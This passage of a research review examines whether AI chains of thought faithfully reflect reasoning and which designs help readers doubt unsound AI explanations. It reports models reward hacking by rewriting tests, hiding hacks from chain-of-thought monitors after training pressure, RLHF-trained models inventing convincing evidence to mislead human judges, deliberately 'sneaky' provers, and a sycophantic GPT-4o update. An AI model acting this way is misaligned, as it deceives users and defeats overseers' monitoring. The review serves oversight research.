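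They then gave the models further training that rewarded only correct paths, much as developers train large reasoning models. The accuracy of the model that had learned from correct traces of mazes with random walls rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Validity is a strict standard here, because one wrong operation makes the whole trace invalid. The longest traces have roughly 850 operations, and at that length a model could get 99.9% of the operations right and still produce a valid trace less than half the time. The paper also describes a "pronounced lack of correlation" between valid traces and correct solutions, which seems too strong for mazes of the kind a model was trained on. The model trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes produced valid traces for 97.7% of the new loop-free mazes it solved.

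The maze experiments show that a trace can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean, but they don't show that this happens in large models. A model trained on irrelevant traces has to learn not to rely on their content, while a model trained on relevant traces doesn't have to. The researchers report largely similar results after retraining an existing 8-billion-parameter language model, but that model is still far smaller than a frontier model.

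In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on question-answering tasks with several kinds of trace in ordinary language, including R1's raw traces and step-by-step traces that a program had generated and could verify. Training on R1's traces produced the most accurate answers in all but one of the models, and training on the program's traces produced the least accurate. Yet readers in the exam study were least likely to find R1's raw traces helpful, so traces that are good for training a model may be poor for explaining it.

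Correct traces also often came before wrong answers. With a Llama model with about a billion parameters, this happened in 94.8% of cases on one dataset, 51.8% on another and 5.5% on a third. These are very small models and the rate depends on the task, but a reader who accepted an answer after finding no fault in its trace would often have been misled.

Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that people should stop describing chain-of-thought tokens as thinking. Valmeekam and colleagues compare readers who find meaning in a model's "aha" to people looking at Rorschach inkblots.

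### When the model needs the text

A chain of thought could still carry information even if readers shouldn't take its wording at face value. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, then uses the text so far to compute the next one. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore describes the tokens as storing the state of a calculation between steps, and distinguishes this function from what they mean when read as English.

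*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides evidence for the storage part. On tasks such as long multiplication, removing everything except numbers and symbols from the models' chains had little effect on accuracy, so the intermediate results mattered more than the words around them. In the sound shirt chain, that would mean keeping $20, $60 and $6 and dropping the explanation.

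The main reply to Kambhampati's group is that a model has to write something down when a task needs more steps in sequence than it can do internally, and a reader may be able to use what it writes. The model that answers "$66" after the friend's remark doesn't have to write anything down first, because copying a number takes almost no work. Hint experiments may therefore understate how informative chains are on long calculations or complicated plans.

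Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for monitoring chains of thought on practical grounds. They accept that this will miss some misbehavior, as every other known way of overseeing AI does, but think it promising enough to use alongside the others. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) supports them. In coding tasks, GPT-4o monitored a stronger reasoning model, o3-mini, for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for instance by rewriting the tests a program is supposed to pass. A monitor that read o3-mini's chain of thought could be much better at catching this than one that saw only its actions and outputs.

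Both sides can be right about different tasks, since a maze trace can be useless as a description of how the model reached its answer while a coding model's chain plainly describes a plan to cheat. But the argument from necessity, that a model must write out reasoning that is too hard to do internally, has two gaps. First, the model has to store its intermediate results somewhere, but not necessarily in a form people can read. In the multiplication experiments, models did well even when special tokens replaced the written numbers, although this worked less well with larger numbers. Second, what counts as too hard to do internally changes as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming less informative. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6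 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes.

A chain is also a poorer record of how the model reached its answer if the model can control what it says. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their chains as reassuring. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Greater control removes one reason for thinking that a model couldn't use its chain to hide something, although it doesn't show that the model does so.

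### When training penalizes the text

Training can unintentionally make a model's chain of thought less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related words in the chains became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the chains might have wrongly concluded that the model was hacking much less.

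Together, these figures suggest that for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while openly described ones fell only from 89 to 80. These estimates are approximate because the 26% refers to signs of hacking, not confirmed cases.

The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the rates may not apply to Gemini itself. But there is good reason to think the penalty caused the change, because the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader.

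Even after such training, a chain that describes a hack is strong evidence of one, but a chain that doesn't is weaker evidence that the work was legitimate. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions are hacks and its legitimate solutions never mention hacking. If the model's chains leave out 11.2% of its hacks, a solution whose chain mentions no hack has a 1.2% chance of being a hack. If they leave out 36.4%, the chance is 3.9%. A reader couldn't tell from the chain alone which rate applied.

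## What helps readers believe sound reasoning and doubt unsound reasoning?

Researchers often judge a remedy for misplaced trust by whether it reduces the amount of wrong advice people follow. A remedy that only makes readers more cautious will pass that test, so a good one should also raise d′, a measure of how well readers distinguish sound reasoning from unsound reasoning.

### Making an answer easier to check

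*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the reader verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. The reader can believe the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a path.

Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly but whose explanations always reveal whether its label is right. Someone who labels 80% correctly on her own would accept the AI's label when the explanation shows it is right and label the other images herself. Her score would be 10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%, or 82%.

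Few explanations are as easy to check as the maze path, and even that has limits. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out, and a valid path may not be the shortest. Chains of thought also vary in how easily a reader can check them. She can check the sound chain about the $80 shirt with three small sums, but if a chain recalls who appeared in a music video, she has to look it up.

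Fok and Weld list 29 published tests of whether a person with an AI's explanations does better than either the person or the AI alone. They find a clear gain in only five, which are also the only five in which they judge that the explanation allowed verification. The match is less impressive than it looks, because they classified the explanations when the results were already known. Two of the tests used multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld put one on each side of the line. (In the one they counted as verifiable, people could interact with the AI.)

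Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea by varying how much effort checking took. In five studies with 731 people in total, participants chose a maze's exit with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a fifth of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its path highlighted.

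The highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In 50 × 50 mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Their overall accuracy also rose, which suggests that they weren't simply rejecting more suggestions, right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a sensible choice about effort, since checking a path instead of finding one saves little work in a small maze but a lot in a large one.

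The same information helped less when it was harder to use. Participants who got the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. By contrast, 15 people saw a path that turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion, though each saw only about three.

The explanations in the maze studies made errors easier to spot than a chain of thought does. The researchers designed them so that whenever the AI was wrong, its path visibly went through a wall. When a language model answers wrongly, the mistake in its chain of thought may be a plausible false premise, with nothing to mark it as false. The studies therefore show that people will check when checking is easy, but they don't show how to make it easy to check a page of physics.

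### A confidence number instead of an explanation

A developer could also show the AI's confidence instead of an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that people working with an AI did better than either alone on every task tested, but adding explanations to a display of the AI's confidence did not seem to improve their results further.

In 2026, Cohen, Feng and Bloch reported three experiments that compared the two kinds of help on LSAT logic questions and on abstract visual puzzles, in which people work out which pattern completes a grid.

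On the visual puzzles, fluent explanations again made people more confident but not more accurate, and considerably less likely to recover from the AI's errors. People did significantly better on both measures when they saw the AI's probabilities. They also did better when the AI handled the cases where its confidence was high and left the rest to them.

The LSAT questions gave the opposite result, with the language model's explanations producing the highest accuracy and the most recovery from errors, ahead of both probabilities and explanations written by experts. Cohen and colleagues describe a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy, but the LSAT result means this can't be a general rule.

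They attribute the difference to whether the task is visual or verbal. Fok and Weld's argument suggests a more specific reason. An LSAT question supplies its premises in writing, so a reader can check each sentence of the explanation against the passage. To check a sentence about a visual pattern, the reader has to translate it back into shapes, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. But Fernandes and colleagues' experiment showed that verbal tasks don't guarantee a gain.

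A study of real submissions to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve found results closer to those for the visual puzzles. Evaluators can verify little when judging whether a project deserves funding. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, they made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendations alone. Adding a written explanation made them follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions.

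Like wording matched to the model's confidence, a confidence number can be no more informative than that confidence.

### Making people answer first

Delaying the AI's advice might help if explanations persuade people before they have thought. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think for themselves. One made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

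The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, tried to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three quarters of the time. The table shows results for picking the ingredient. It pools the three forcing designs and compares them with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

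| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them follow wrong advice much less often, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The overall figures imply that they also followed correct advice less often, roughly 67% of the time instead of 72%. Because the advice was correct on three quarters of the questions, that small loss cancelled most of the larger gain on the other quarter.

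So the designs made people more cautious, but they also seem to have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By the same rough calculation, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. With an AI that was wrong half the time, the designs would have raised accuracy by about 7 points. The added caution would be a bigger drawback with an AI that is nearly always right.

Participants who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less. A company that chooses the design users say they prefer could easily pick the one that misleads them most.

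The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results provide little evidence about answering first in particular. The readers who depend most on a chain of thought can often only guess at the answer, which gives them little to compare with the AI's.

### Arguing both sides

Readers who can't produce an answer may still be able to compare two arguments. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations made readers more cautious, but d′ was about the same as with a raw trace. An older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), had a similar result. In it, 80 people each judged whether 20 factual claims were true. Earlier volunteers had written the claims to be hard to verify.

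There were five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claim, and the second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. The third saw the claim with a paragraph giving ChatGPT's verdict and reasons, and the fourth saw it with ChatGPT's arguments for both true and false, side by side. The fifth saw the Wikipedia paragraphs and the same ChatGPT paragraph as the third group. ChatGPT had also been given the Wikipedia paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

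For the d′ values here, a reader counts as accepting the AI's answer whenever her verdict matched the one in the one-sided explanation, whether or not she saw that explanation.

| What readers saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
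| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

People accepted many fewer of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts when given both sides than when given the one-sided explanation, but they also accepted many fewer of its right ones. Their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, measured by d′, was practically the same with either format. On these figures, the one-sided explanation therefore leads to more correct judgments if the AI is right more than 60% of the time, and the two-sided explanation does if it is right less often.

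The readers' comments suggest that two arguments were no more informative than one because ChatGPT could often argue well for a falsehood. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT ranked him third in the supporting paragraph and fifth in the opposing one, and nothing in the wording showed which rank was made up.

The format worked best when ChatGPT failed to argue opposing sides as asked and instead supported the same answer on both. In about 27% of the explanations readers gave for their judgments, they had noticed this agreement and adopted the shared answer. A stronger model would probably argue the false side more competently and remove that clue.

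Reading the Wikipedia paragraphs gave a slightly higher d′ but took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of 1.0. Adding the one-sided explanation to the paragraphs raised accuracy when ChatGPT was right and lowered it when ChatGPT was wrong. Explanations similarly undid the benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment. With 16 people per group, the four kinds of help all differed in d′ by no more than about one standard error, so their order could easily be due to chance.

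### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in one preregistered experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two pictures of jars. They answered each question once before and once after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong about half the time.

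A control group saw the advice with an ordinary explanation. The other groups saw one of these changes:

- **Disclaimer:** the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.
- **Highlighting:** words to which the model had given a low probability appeared in pink or red.
- **Unstated answer:** the advice argued for an answer without naming it, so people had to work out which one it meant.

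The table covers LSAT questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio, which is Bo and colleagues' main measure, is the share of right advice people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
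| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 |

Highlighting mostly made people follow less advice, whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, prompting an LLM judge to look for omissions makes it flag more clean chains along with the flawed ones. Highlighting may have had this effect because the colors marked the model's uncertainty about individual words, which can be high even when its uncertainty about the argument is low. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

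The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio (p = .04). The ratio is unreliable because it can rise when people merely become more cautious. The trusting reader from earlier, who accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, has a ratio of 1.33. The cautious reader, who accepts 40% and 20%, has a ratio of 2, although both have the same d′. But caution alone can't explain the disclaimer group's result, because that group followed more of the right advice as well as less of the wrong advice.

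The result is surprising because the same sentence followed every piece of advice, so it couldn't indicate which advice was wrong. The sentence may have prompted people to reread the question, or the improvement may be due to chance. The rise in d′ is only about one and a half standard errors, and the ratio's improvement was the only significant result among twelve such comparisons across the two tasks. No remedy significantly improved the ratio for the jars.

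Even if the effect is real, it may not last. Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. Most chatbot users have already seen hundreds of disclaimers.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. Across all groups on the LSAT questions, it rose more after they followed wrong advice or ignored right advice than after they made the better choice.

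### Paying people to be right

Readers who know how to check an answer may not think it worth the effort. In one of the maze studies, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested rewards on a different problem, in which the best response was often to give no answer.

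The five experiments had 3,132 participants. The researchers asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as what pet a character has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, and let them decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that language models tend to make up, and the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

In the first two experiments, which had no rewards, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time without AI, and 6% and 3% of the time when they could ask it. The other three experiments added rewards for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the second experiment in the table, people saw a reminder of the payments with every question. In the third, the AI's advice also appeared automatically.

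| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, no reward → reward | Correct, no reward → reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards mentioned once | None | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
| | On request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Rewards repeated | None | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| | On request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Advice automatic | None | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| | Always shown | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Rewards helped people who had access to the AI, but fell far short of undoing the harm. Where advice was optional, people offered rewards asked for it on about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 without rewards. They also gave more right answers, so some must have known or been able to find answers that they would otherwise have replaced with the AI's. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked anything up.

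Even with money at stake, people with AI answered questions they should have declined. Based on the published rates, they would have lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, while people without AI would have lost 3 to 8 cents. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Higher confidence helps explain this. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who could win or lose money rated theirs at 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it.

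These experiments can't show whether rewards help people tell right advice from wrong. The AI was nearly always wrong, so ignoring it was almost always the right decision, and a person who had become suspicious of everything would look the same as one who had learned to spot errors. An experiment with equal amounts of right and wrong advice could distinguish the two. The researchers had also instructed the model to answer briefly, so the results show how readily people accept a bare answer, not how they respond to reasoning.

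### Training models on human approval

All these remedies try to change how readers judge the model's text, and leave the text itself mostly unchanged. Training the model does change the text, and can make readers' checks fail.

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, this training rewards the model for producing them.

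In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it using either a model that predicts how people judge such arguments or one that predicts which chatbot replies people generally prefer.

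For the other task, programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They had noticed that people checking code usually try a few simple tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had 3 minutes per question and the students 10 minutes per program. The figures for wrong outputs come from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

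| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted | Incorrect judgments overall |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

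Training removed the signs that people had used to catch mistakes. Before training, the model's argument for a wrong answer sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reader cited statistics the model had made up about the economic benefits of open-access publishing as the reason for agreeing with it.

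The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator tried but only 27% of the full test set. The earlier program for the same problem passed 58%, but it was easier to reject because it was neatly divided into parts and the error was easy to find.

Looking for contradictions helps readers spot unsound reasoning only while models leave them in. Training on approval weakens this check because it rewards a model for removing contradictions even when its answer stays wrong.

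Wen and colleagues tested a detector that inspects a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

The experiment used small models and tight time limits. For the questions, it used arguments written to support a choice, which are closer to one-sided explanations than to raw traces. It doesn't show how much of this effect exists in current products, but it does identify the cause fairly well, because when the researchers trained models on whether the output was actually correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

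### Training models to be checkable

Rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself make them easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this by training a strong model, the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier. The prover solved school arithmetic problems, and the verifier predicted whether each solution was right.

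The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. The sneaky role kept supplying new kinds of convincing wrong solutions to train on. A verifier trained only on unintentional mistakes might reward a solution for looking tidy.

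As training continued, people who had played no part in it also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions under a time limit. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same procedure also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which a developer has to keep out of use. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to check, while training for checkability reduced accuracy somewhat.

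Wen and colleagues' training and the prover-verifier game both reward a model for convincing a weaker judge, but the game rewards the helpful prover only if its solution is also right. The game therefore needs an answer key during training. Answer keys are easy to get for arithmetic and much harder to get for questions about a lease or a combination of medicines, where readers most need help.

Both problems later appeared in widely used models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited this behavior.

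Reasoning models have moved in the other direction, toward rewards for answers that a program can check. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes an early version, R1-Zero, which was trained this way and wrote chains of thought that were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the chains more readable but slightly lowered performance. That reward improves fluency but gives a model no reason to write steps that a reader can verify.

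A developer who wants checkable reasoning also has to decide which text to train. Rewarding or penalizing the raw trace can teach a model to leave things out of it, as Google's accidental penalty apparently did. It would be safer to reward checkability only in the solution the user sees and leave the raw trace alone, although training on one may still affect the other.
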